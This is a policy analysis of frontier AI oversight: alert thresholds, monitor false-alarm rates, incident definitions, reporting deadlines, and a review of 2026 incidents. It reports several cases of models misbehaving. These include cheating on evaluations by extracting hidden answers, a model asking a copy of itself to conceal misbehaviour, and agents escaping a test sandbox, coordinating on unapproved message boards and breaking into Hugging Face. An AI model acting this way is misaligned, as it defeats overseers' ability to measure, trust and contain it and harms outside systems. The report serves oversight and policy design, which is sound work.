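An indicator can keep growing while the regulator waits for the next report. If it doubles every d days and the regulator sees it up to L days late, then in the worst case:

growth before the regulator sees it = 2^(L ÷ d)

Suppose a developer measures an indicator every 90 days and takes 30 days to prepare each report. If the indicator crosses the alert threshold just after one measurement, the next measurement comes almost 90 days later and the report 30 days after that, so L is 120 days. With a doubling time of 89 days, the indicator will have grown by a factor of 2^(120 ÷ 89), or about 2.5. With a doubling time of 122 days, the factor is about 2.

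The regulator has to hear about the crossing before the indicator reaches the action threshold. The developer may also need time after the alert, R days, to put the safeguard in place. The alert threshold must therefore satisfy:

alert threshold ≤ action threshold ÷ 2^((L + R) ÷ d)

The table gives the highest workable alert threshold as a percentage of the action threshold.

| Arrangement | L + R | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 122 days |
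|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly measurement, 30 days to report | 120 days | 39% | 51% |
| The same, plus 30 days to install a safeguard | 150 days | 31% | 43% |
| Monthly measurement, 5 days to report | 35 days | 76% | 82% |
| Weekly measurement, 2 days to report | 9 days | 93% | 95% |

Suppose a safeguard must be in place when agents can complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. Under the quarterly arrangement in the first row, the developer would have to alert the regulator when this task length reached about 16 hours if it doubled every 89 days, or 20 hours if it doubled every 122 days. If the developer's best model were already at 25 hours, no quarterly scheme could give enough warning, and the regulator would have to ask for faster reports or an earlier safeguard.

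A low alert threshold causes pointless alerts, because many models that cross it will never come near the action threshold. Faster reporting allows a higher alert threshold and so fewer of these alerts. Only crossings need to be reported quickly. A developer that measures an indicator weekly can send the full series in a quarterly report but be required to report any crossing within two days.

Google DeepMind used similar reasoning in the first version of its safety framework in 2024. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, and after every three months of fine-tuning. It planned a safety buffer large enough to cover the gap between tests. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows for more frequent tests or different alert thresholds if faster progress makes the buffer inadequate.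 These thresholds alert the company's own staff, and the company would need a duty to notify a regulator as well.

The formula assumes steady doubling, which only roughly describes how models improve. A new model can be suddenly much more capable than the last, and the previous year's average would then be a poor guide. Regulators can partly guard against this by requiring a test of every new model before staff use it widely, in addition to the tests on fixed dates.

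Percentages are another exception, because they cannot double beyond 100%. The share of Anthropic's research led by AI rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. If it kept rising by the same number of points each month, it would reach about 43% after another 120 days. But many shares follow an S-shaped curve, on which the odds (the AI-led share divided by the rest) grow at a constant rate. If the share started at 1%, its odds doubled about every 35 days, and at that rate it would reach about 79% after another 120 days. Two readings are not enough to tell which path is right. A regulator that expected a straight line and set its alert threshold at 33%, for an action threshold of 50%, could receive the alert long after the share had passed 50%. Until it has several readings, the regulator should use the S-shaped curve, which is more cautious.

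### False alarms and the two-stage review

Some alerts come from single events rather than trends, such as when a monitor flags an agent that may be trying to escape. Thresholds for these alerts are hard to set, mainly because serious events are far rarer than ordinary ones.

A developer has one million agent runs a day, and one of them is serious. The developer's monitor catches 90% of serious runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. A second review then removes 499 of every 500 false flags and keeps 95% of the real ones.

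| Stage | Serious runs per day | Harmless runs per day | Share that is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1 | 999,999 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 0.9 | About 1,000 | 0.09% |
| Kept by the second review | 0.86 | About 2 | 30% |

A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand still produces about 1,100 false flags for every real one. After the second review, about three reports a day remain, and about 30% of them are real. Together, the two stages catch 85.5% of serious runs (0.9 × 0.95) and would miss about one a week.

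The 30% depends heavily on how common serious runs are. If there were one every ten days instead of one a day, the second review would still let through about two false reports a day, and only 4% of the reports would be real. With the same monitor, a developer whose agents behaved better would therefore send the regulator a higher share of false reports. Regulators should not treat that higher share as evidence of carelessness.

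The second review would also take a lot of labour if people did it. At ten minutes each, 1,000 flags a day would take 167 hours to review, the work of about 21 full-time reviewers. Developers will therefore tend to give most of this work to another AI model, as Anthropic already does. But if the second model resembles the first, both may miss the same kind of misbehaviour, and their combined detection rate would then be lower than the product of their separate rates.

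Sidhu and colleagues list balancing sensitivity against alert fatigue as an unsolved problem. Alert fatigue occurs when reviewers stop paying attention because so many alerts are false. They also ask whether all companies should sort alerts the same way, which affects what a regulator should receive.

If 15 such companies sent the regulator every raw flag, it would get about 15,000 a day, which is too many to manage. Nearly all would be false, and many would contain private data or company secrets. If developers instead reported only what their investigators had confirmed, the regulator would see few false alarms, but it would wait longer for reports, and each company alone would decide which cases to investigate and when each investigation was finished.

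Developers should send the regulator an individual report on each alert that survives the second review. This would produce about 43 reports a day from the 15 companies, which a small team could handle if each began as a short standard notice. Developers should mark these reports as unconfirmed and send their conclusions later. They should also send monthly totals for every stage, because a sudden fall in the number of alerts that survive the second review could mean that someone had tightened the filter.

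As with misuse detectors, random samples reveal little about what the second review misses. In the example, the second review wrongly discards a serious run about once every 22 days, along with about 22,000 harmless ones. An inspector who read 100 randomly chosen discarded flags a day would find such a mistake about every seven months. Staged incidents are again the better check. If the reviewers kept 190 out of 200 without knowing they were staged, the 95% figure would be believable, at least for similar incidents.

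### When the scoring rule decides the result

These calculations assume that a developer can measure the indicator. That assumption can fail badly, as it did in June 2026 when METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The indicator is attractive to regulators because it expresses general ability in ordinary units of time.

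Sol cheated in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
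|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range that the tests measure reliably |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes sense because the model has not shown that it can do the task, but this may understate its ability, since it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Discarding such attempts avoids assuming that the model could or could not do the task, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes could be appropriate for some risks, since finding and exploiting a flaw in a test is itself a hacking skill.

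With an alert threshold of 16 hours and an action threshold of 40 hours, the standard method would have produced no alert, while the other two would have put Sol past the action threshold. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. An indicator that doubles every 89 days would take more than a year to grow that much, so the choice of scoring rule mattered far more than a 120-day reporting delay.

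METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard score would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. It also judged that the model could not fully automate AI research. This was a sensible use of the evidence, but a regulator would want to see the other scores. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR understood the review to cover confidentiality and changed none of its conclusions.

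A reporting agreement should specify in advance how to score cheating, which tools the model gets and how many attempts it may make. It should require all three estimates whenever cheating affects the result. If the estimates fall on different sides of an alert threshold, the developer should notify the regulator, because a notice takes little effort. If they fall on different sides of an action threshold, an outside evaluator should examine the disputed tasks while the safeguard is in place.

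The rate of cheating is also a useful indicator, but a falling rate is not always a good sign. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's faults were easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. It warned that if later models showed far fewer faults, they might have learned to hide them. OpenAI shared incidents with METR in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. An alert threshold should therefore cover a sharp, unexplained fall in misbehaviour as well as a rise, and such a fall should prompt questions about what changed in training and whether the monitors still catch staged cases.

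### Who sets the values and who may change them

At present, developers mostly choose their own thresholds. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, but does not set them. The EU's Code of Practice goes a little further. According to METR's comparison of safety policies, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk for each major danger, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This means there is always a higher threshold to monitor, though the company still decides where to set it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that member companies find it hard to set and evaluate thresholds for cyber risks.

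Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should in principle set the risk tolerance, through a democratically legitimate process. The US Federal Aviation Administration does this for aircraft, allowing fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane. Regulators can judge that target against aviation's long record of flights and accidents. Frontier AI has no similar record, so a regulator's first tolerance would be mostly a political judgement about acceptable harm. That is a good reason for a public body to set it, since developers have no special authority on how much danger other people should accept.

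The developer knows more about its models and tests, so it should propose the indicator values that correspond to the tolerance. An independent testing body could then check these values and apply the same scoring rules to every company. The regulator would be left to set the tolerance and make sure that reports arrive early enough, both of which it can realistically do.

Threshold values also need revision as models change, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) illustrates. Gemini 3 Pro met the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks but not its "critical capability level", the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older hacking test but none of the 13 in a newer one from start to finish. With only one challenge left unsolved, the older test could measure little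 further progress.

The other reason concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had met the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro did not meet it, even though its scores on one biology benchmark had improved significantly. Between the two assessments, Google DeepMind had revised its framework to focus on expected real-world harm instead of capability alone. The new method may well be better, and the company kept its safeguards in place as a precaution. But an outsider cannot tell from the two results how much of the change came from the model and how much from the new threshold.

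Developers can prevent this confusion by assessing the same model under both the old and the new rules whenever they change a threshold. If the old rule would have raised an alert, they should tell the regulator. They should make the same comparison when the test, tools, computation per task or monitoring changes, or when an indicator starts growing faster. For example, if an indicator's doubling time shortened from 122 to 89 days, a quarterly scheme would have to lower its alert threshold from 51% to 39% of the action threshold.

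Google DeepMind's framework also lets staff update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if they judge the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant. This is reasonable for an internal warning that came too early, but in a regulatory scheme it would let a company raise a threshold just as it became inconvenient. The developer should have to report the crossing before arguing for a higher threshold, and any increase would need the regulator's consent. The developer could lower a threshold immediately.

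Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. The versions they assessed also allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to consider competitors' actions when deciding whether their own safeguards were adequate. A tolerance set by a regulator would not change when companies relaxed their own thresholds. Without one, two companies can keep relaxing their thresholds in response to each other, and both can end up with much higher risk while staying close to the industry norm.

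### Fixed numbers and expert judgement

Companies disagree about whether thresholds should be numerical. According to METR's comparison, Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds because it thinks they offer "important flexibility" while understanding of frontier risks is still developing. xAI's framework emphasises quantitative thresholds. Google DeepMind combines the two, using numerical tests to inform assessments that it says will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

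The case for judgement is strongest where the indicator is a poor measure of the danger. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, many of whom doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for automated research. One said that the more concrete a red line became, the further it moved from the risk of runaway progress that it was meant to capture. For instance, a 50% limit on the share of research led by AI is easy to check, but research could accelerate dangerously at 40% or remain slow at 70%. A developer could also divide its tasks differently to stay below the limit. There is also a practical argument for judgement, since METR needed it to reach any conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol from three incompatible numbers.

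Relying on judgement also has a weakness, because outsiders can rarely show that a judgement was wrong. If a framework requires safeguards to reduce risk to an acceptable level, the company that wrote it also decides what is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the 2026 framework, approves of several changes but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Stelling and colleagues add that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard for regulators to tell whether a company has kept its promises.

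A precise threshold gives a regulator little to enforce if the developer's response is optional. xAI defined the harm it wanted to prevent as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, which is more precise than most companies' definitions. But it said only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risk became material and unjustifiable.

An alert only obliges the developer to send a notice and answer questions, so a crude number is good enough to trigger one. The alert should go out automatically when the number crosses its threshold, without giving the developer a chance to explain the number away first. A pause or a major restriction can cost a great deal, so experts should be able to consider evidence that the number leaves out. Even then, the safeguard would apply by default once an indicator reached its action threshold, and the developer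 could depart from it only by giving written reasons that an independent evaluator accepted.

Nobody has a well-tested threshold for research automation, so a regulator could begin with alerts only. It might require developers to send a notice when the AI-led share of working time passes 30%, 40% and 50%, and to explain each time what people still check. After a year or two, it could compare those notices with measured changes in the pace of research and in the number of serious errors. It would then have some evidence for choosing an action threshold, or for replacing the indicator if the share predicted neither.

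## Emergency reports: triggers, deadlines and contents

Alert thresholds suit dangers that build up over weeks or months, such as rising scores on hacking tests. If an AI agent is already inside a hospital's network, the regulator needs to hear within hours, and the developer needs to know immediately whether it must report the event. In the United States, whether it must report depends mainly on state law. According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), no federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

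### What counts as an incident

Rules can define a reportable emergency as harm that has happened, a risk of harm, or an AI system crossing a limit. Most rules combine these.

| Rule | Term | Events covered | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls | Harm done, except for deception |
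| New York RAISE Act, 2025 bill (since amended) | Safety incident | Critical harm; also weight theft, failed controls and similar events that show an increased risk of it | Harm done or risked |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incident | Death; serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | Harm done, except for some breaches |
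| US federal guidance, October 2026 (voluntary) | Control incident | Significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's limits | Limit crossed |
| Same guidance | Control near miss | Events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident | Risk of crossing a limit |

SB 53 leaves out some serious events because nobody was hurt. If an intruder copies a frontier model's weights, the developer has to report the theft to California only if it leads to death or injury. Deception by a model is the only category that requires no injury, but behaviour in a test designed to elicit deception doesn't count. The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the developer assesses itself.

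New York's legislature first chose a wider definition in the RAISE Act, but amendments then brought the act closer to California's law, so developers should not rely on the 2025 wording.

The US federal definitions were written by the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA. According to a summary in the National Law Review, an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its data, while in a control incident the AI system causes the problem. Examples include an agent that makes unauthorised payments, operates machinery or contacts outsiders. Such an event counts as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

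"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If someone hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat its actions as instructed. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by an executive of the security company Mitiga, criticises the exclusion of such cases as a blind spot.

The exclusion works badly in a trigger for emergency reports, though it makes sense for research into whether models misbehave on their own initiative. Investigators may need days to find out whether anyone instructed the agent, and a hospital that has lost its records needs the same help either way. Regulators could require reports of both kinds of event and ask who, if anyone, gave the instruction, accepting "unknown" as an answer.

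The following hypothetical events show how much the result depends on the definition.

| Event | SB 53 | EU Code | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Reportable | Not a control incident, because no agent acted uninstructed |
| An agent in training deceives its monitor and reaches the internet | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Reportable if it amounts to a serious breach | Control incident |
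| An agent breaks into a hospital's records without deceiving its developer, and nobody is hurt | Probably not reportable | Reportable if the breach is serious | Control incident |
| Commands hidden in a web page make an agent delete a company's database | Probably not reportable | Reportable if the damage is serious | Not a control incident, because an attacker instructed the agent |
| A firewall stops an agent from entering a hospital's network | Not reportable | Not reportable | Near miss |

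No single definition is certain to cover all of the first four events. A regulator that wanted reports of all four would have to combine three triggers: serious harm, unauthorised access to model weights, and any escape from control that affects an outside system.

### Deadlines and when they start

The rules also differ in how long a developer has to report and which event starts that period. Kodama and Chen give the Californian, New York and EU time limits in the table.

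| Rule | Deadline | What starts it | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | California Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53, imminent danger | 24 hours | The developer discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police, a public safety agency or another appropriate authority |
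| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | In the 2025 bill, the developer learned of the incident or had facts supporting a reasonable belief in one | New York State |
| EU Code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | European AI Office |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | Same |
| EU Code, death | 10 days | Same | Same |
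| EU Code, other serious harm | 15 days | Same | Same |
| US securities rules, for public companies | Four business days | The company determines that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors | The public |

California's 24-hour rule applies only when an event already qualifies as a critical safety incident. An event may not qualify if a model seems about to cause a death but has not yet injured anyone or deceived its developer. The developer can also send the urgent notice to the police instead of the Office of Emergency Services, which might then not learn of the incident until later in the 15-day reporting period. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the clause that sets fines of up to $1 million names only large developers.

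Four moments matter in any incident:

- occurrence, when the event happens
- detection, when the developer's monitors or staff first notice it
- judgement, when the developer decides that it meets the legal definition
- notice, when the developer tells the regulator

Suppose an agent breaks into a supplier's server on 1 March. The developer's reviewers notice on 20 March, and its engineers and lawyers agree on 10 April that the event is reportable. A deadline of 15 days from detection falls on 4 April. A deadline of 72 hours from the judgement that the event is reportable falls on 13 April, nine days later, even though 72 hours is a much shorter period. Under the 72-hour rule, if the lawyers argued until June, the company could wait until then to report and still meet the deadline.

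A deadline that runs from the company's judgement that an incident is reportable gives companies a reason to decide slowly. Even a company acting in good faith can be slow, because "serious" harm and "materially increased" risk are hard to assess while the facts are still coming in. The deadline in the securities rules also runs from the company's judgement. Companies must decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay, but the rules set no number of days for the decision.

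SB 53 is ambiguous about when its 15-day deadline starts. A cautious developer would count from when it noticed the event. Another could argue that it discovers a "critical safety incident" only when it concludes that the event meets the definition. Deciding when the EU's deadline starts also takes some judgement, since a power failure can be obvious for weeks before anyone traces it to an agent.

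It is reasonable to wait before reporting, because a deadline that starts with the first automatic flag would produce reports on thousands of harmless events and distract engineers who should spend the first hours stopping the agent. Regulators could address both concerns by starting the clock when the developer's second review does not dismiss an alert, or when an employee or outsider credibly reports the event. The developer would then have 24 hours to send a short, unconfirmed notice if the agent may have reached an outside system, and 72 hours otherwise. A full report could follow once the developer has judged the event.

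None of these deadlines limits the time between occurrence and detection. A developer that checks its logs once a month will notice events about 15 days late on average, and sometimes 30. Anthropic took 72 days to detect a false tip that one of its models sent to Philadelphia police in July 2026. The EU Code addresses detection more directly by requiring signatories to watch media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give outsiders clear ways to report problems, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. Each incident report should include all four dates, so that a regulator can see whether poor monitoring, slow decisions or late paperwork caused the delay.

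### What the first notice should contain

A first notice should be short enough to write in half an hour. It helps the regulator warn people and decide whether the danger is continuing. The entries below describe an invented incident.

| Item | Example entry | Why the regulator needs it at once |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Began about 02:10 UTC on 3 March; detected at 09:40 | Possible victims know which logs to check |
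| Model | Unreleased coding model, checkpoint 14; 300 employees also use it | Officials can ask where else the model is running |
| Systems reached | A hospital supplier's file server; possibly one other | Officials can check that the owners know |
| Whether it continues | Unknown; two agents unaccounted for | This determines the urgency of the response |
| What the developer has stopped | Training run paused and stolen password cancelled; employees still use the model | Officials can see what remains exposed |
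| Contact | Engineer on duty, with a telephone number answered all night | Questions don't have to wait until morning |

Developers must be able to answer "unknown" to any of these items except the contact. If a developer may send only confirmed facts, it will delay the whole notice until it has confirmed all of them.

Developers can report the cause later, because investigators must first reconstruct what the agent did. The federal guidance recommends that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them. Later reports can also list all affected parties and describe the harm and the repairs. The guidance advises developers to describe and explain the unsanctioned actions, because a list of compromised systems would not show why the agent went beyond its task.

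Under the EU Code, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. For example, a developer that learns on 1 March that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, reports it on 6 March and resolves it on 30 April would have to send an update by 3 April and the final report by 29 June. The reports must include the chain of events, a root cause analysis, any patterns found in monitoring after release, and the corrective measures taken or recommended.

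Under the federal guidance, developers should notify, as well as the regulator, the owners of any system that an agent compromised, including those it passed through on the way to its final target. They should also share timelines and transcripts with the people handling the response for those systems.

Regulators should give developers an emergency contact that someone answers at all hours, and both sides should test it, because a prompt notice doesn't help until someone reads it. OpenAI told the Australian government about a breach of a government website by emailing a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The Chinese developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it already had 24-hour communication arrangements with government agencies for particular kinds of risk.

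That institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI in late 2025. Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that OpenAI introduced one for misaligned behaviour in September 2026. A company's own framework can speed up its decisions, but regulators need a common form to compare notices from several companies.

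### Whether to include near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) takes a broader view than the state laws, counting as incidents both events that caused harm and those that could have but did not. The uses it lists for the information include preventing repeat failures, finding new risks, testing whether safeguards work and pricing insurance.

The main argument for reporting near misses is that they are more common than disasters, so regulators can learn from them sooner. Suppose 2% of escapes from a developer's test environments cause serious harm. The developer has 50 escapes in one quarter, makes a repair, and has 25 in the next. That fall is unlikely to be due to chance. But a regulator that received reports only of serious harm would have a 36% chance of receiving none in the quarter before the repair and a 60% chance in the quarter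 after. It therefore could not tell from one quarter without reports whether the repair had worked.

Critics worry first about the number of reports, which is partly why the Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary channels for near misses. If Anthropic's monitor blocked 21,000 decisions in a month, as in the earlier example, and each counted as a near miss, individual reports from that company alone would overwhelm a small agency.

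Developers could instead count most near misses in their routine reports and send individual reports only on the closest calls. An event would need its own report if luck or the last remaining safeguard prevented a reportable incident. If a firewall stopped an agent and two further barriers stood behind it, the developer would just include the event in the count. If the agent got past every barrier and failed only because the hospital's server was switched off, the developer would send an individual report.

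This test is open to interpretation, as are the words "significant" and "reasonably foreseeable" in the federal definitions. For example, companies may disagree about whether two safeguards are independent. Published examples would reduce such disagreements, and the regulator could add more as difficult cases arose. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop also called for consistent terms and common reporting formats, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

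The hardest objection is that a duty to report could make companies less candid. Hoefer points out that a good report may state exactly what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Staff who expect this may write vaguely or avoid investigating. Independent Australia suggests treating prompt reporting differently from concealment and giving regulators confidential details while the public sees standard summaries. Legal protection for reports would help too, although it should not excuse the underlying harm.

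A purely voluntary system also discourages candour, because a company that describes its near misses attracts questions and bad publicity, while a rival that keeps quiet appears safer. Requiring every developer to report its most serious near misses removes this disadvantage for the honest company.

In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* described a plan to make reports mandatory for deaths, disruption to critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and voluntary for near misses and operational failures. This would keep the number of mandatory reports low. But an agent that entered a power company's control system and left without causing disruption could count as a near miss, and the regulator might never learn how the agent got in.

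### Events in training, evaluation and internal use

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommends classifying frontier AI development as a "security-critical" sector, alongside civilian nuclear power, aviation and dangerous life-science research. But its mandatory reporting scheme would apply after deployment. Release is a convenient boundary because unfinished models often behave strangely and developers test them to find faults.

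The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence against limiting the scheme to released models. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, and about half reached an outside party, according to TechRadar. A scheme limited to released models could have missed them, and it would also miss incidents involving models that only employees use.

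Regulators can exclude ordinary test results from emergency reports without excluding everything that happens during a test. If evaluators create a fake bank and an agent robs it, the result belongs in the routine report. If the agent leaves the test environment and tries to rob a real bank, the developer should treat it as an emergency, even though the test was meant to provoke theft. SB 53's exemption for tests designed to elicit deception would be safer if it said that it doesn't cover what an agent does outside the test environment.

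An agent that disables an internal monitor during an ordinary coding task has caused a control incident, even if it never reaches the internet. The developer should report the incident promptly because the same weakness may exist wherever that monitor is in use. If the agent disables the monitor during a staged attack on it, that is a test result, not an incident.

### The federal guidance and the White House process

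NIST, NSA and CISA published their guidance on 16 October 2026. It recommends that developers first meet any legal reporting duties, including those for cyber incidents. They should then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Developers should also tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

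The guidance creates no legal duty, although the National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. CAISSI may also struggle to use many reports. It had no permanent leader in November and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

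President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force task force on 4 October. Days later, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted visa applications on a live government website, the task force said that companies must report incidents immediately and remedy the harm. It called this a national security duty, not an optional step, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The statement named no penalties, and UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that nobody had specified how the government would check compliance.

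At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a reporting system. The system is meant to warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and other problems, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The members discussed no new laws or rules. They have 120 days, until around 12 February 2027, to settle the government's approach.

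Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). By November the emphasis had moved towards incentives. Officials asked federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months to encourage reporting, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that Michael described progress on national standards for incident reports at the same meeting.

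On 3 December, the task force met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord. They agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The announced milestones include no date for incident reporting. The accord does not require companies to notify regulators and sets no reporting deadlines, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*.

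In early December, the demand for immediate disclosure still had no published definition, time limit or penalty. A developer could reasonably expect trouble if it concealed an incident, but it could not look up whether a blocked escape counted as one or whether "immediately" meant an hour or a week. Michael's system could settle both questions, but making the answers binding would probably require Congress to act or an agency to issue a rule under its existing powers.

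### Australia's planned duty

Australia plans to go further. On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that AI companies would have to notify the government of security incidents and allow independent evaluation of their models. A new regulator would be able to impose "significant penalties", according to Business Standard. The government had ordered a review after an OpenAI model hacked a government website, and it accepted all of the review's recommendations, including a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop models they create from causing harm.

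The government was still writing the legislation when Albanese spoke, so the announcement did not oblige any developer to report, and as of December the duty is best treated as planned. Accounts of the announcement give no start date, deadline or definition of a security incident. The bill needs to cover breaches like the one that prompted the announcement, which involved an OpenAI prototype still in training. A duty limited to released models would not have applied. OpenAI notified Australia of the breach in September, though it had happened in June, and a duty that started only when the company judged the breach reportable might have allowed the same delay.

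## How the emergency rules fared in the incidents of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in 2026 that tested these definitions and deadlines in practice. Only the Californian and EU rules applied at the time, and the European Commission was not due to begin enforcing the EU rules until August. New York's law was not yet in effect and the federal guidance came out later, so any judgement below about how those two would have applied is counterfactual. Any estimate of the time a better signal would have saved is also counterfactual.

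### Hugging Face, July

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off their usual safety filters and confined them to a test environment that should have had no internet access. Agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, looking for information that would help them pass the test.

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and the outside investigators.

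| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in OpenAI's training runs are already using message boards that nobody has approved |
| 8 July | An agent in the hacking test sets up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its own network |
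| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. It had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers but could not tell which model was behind them. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes how OpenAI found out. On 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack, unaware that its own agents were responsible. Four days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that had turned up in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

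METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) established the scale of the incident. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, accounted for roughly 5%.

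The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. They agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards or its own investigation had worked, so their report does not establish when OpenAI should have noticed. Greenblatt says that agents had been using unapproved message boards since May. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI detected irregular activity that month. If it did, the company failed to act adequately on a warning for about two months, but if it only reconstructed the May activity afterwards, its monitoring was at fault.

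#### Why California required no report

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, and nobody had died or been injured. Only the fourth category, deception by a model, could still apply, and it has several conditions of its own.

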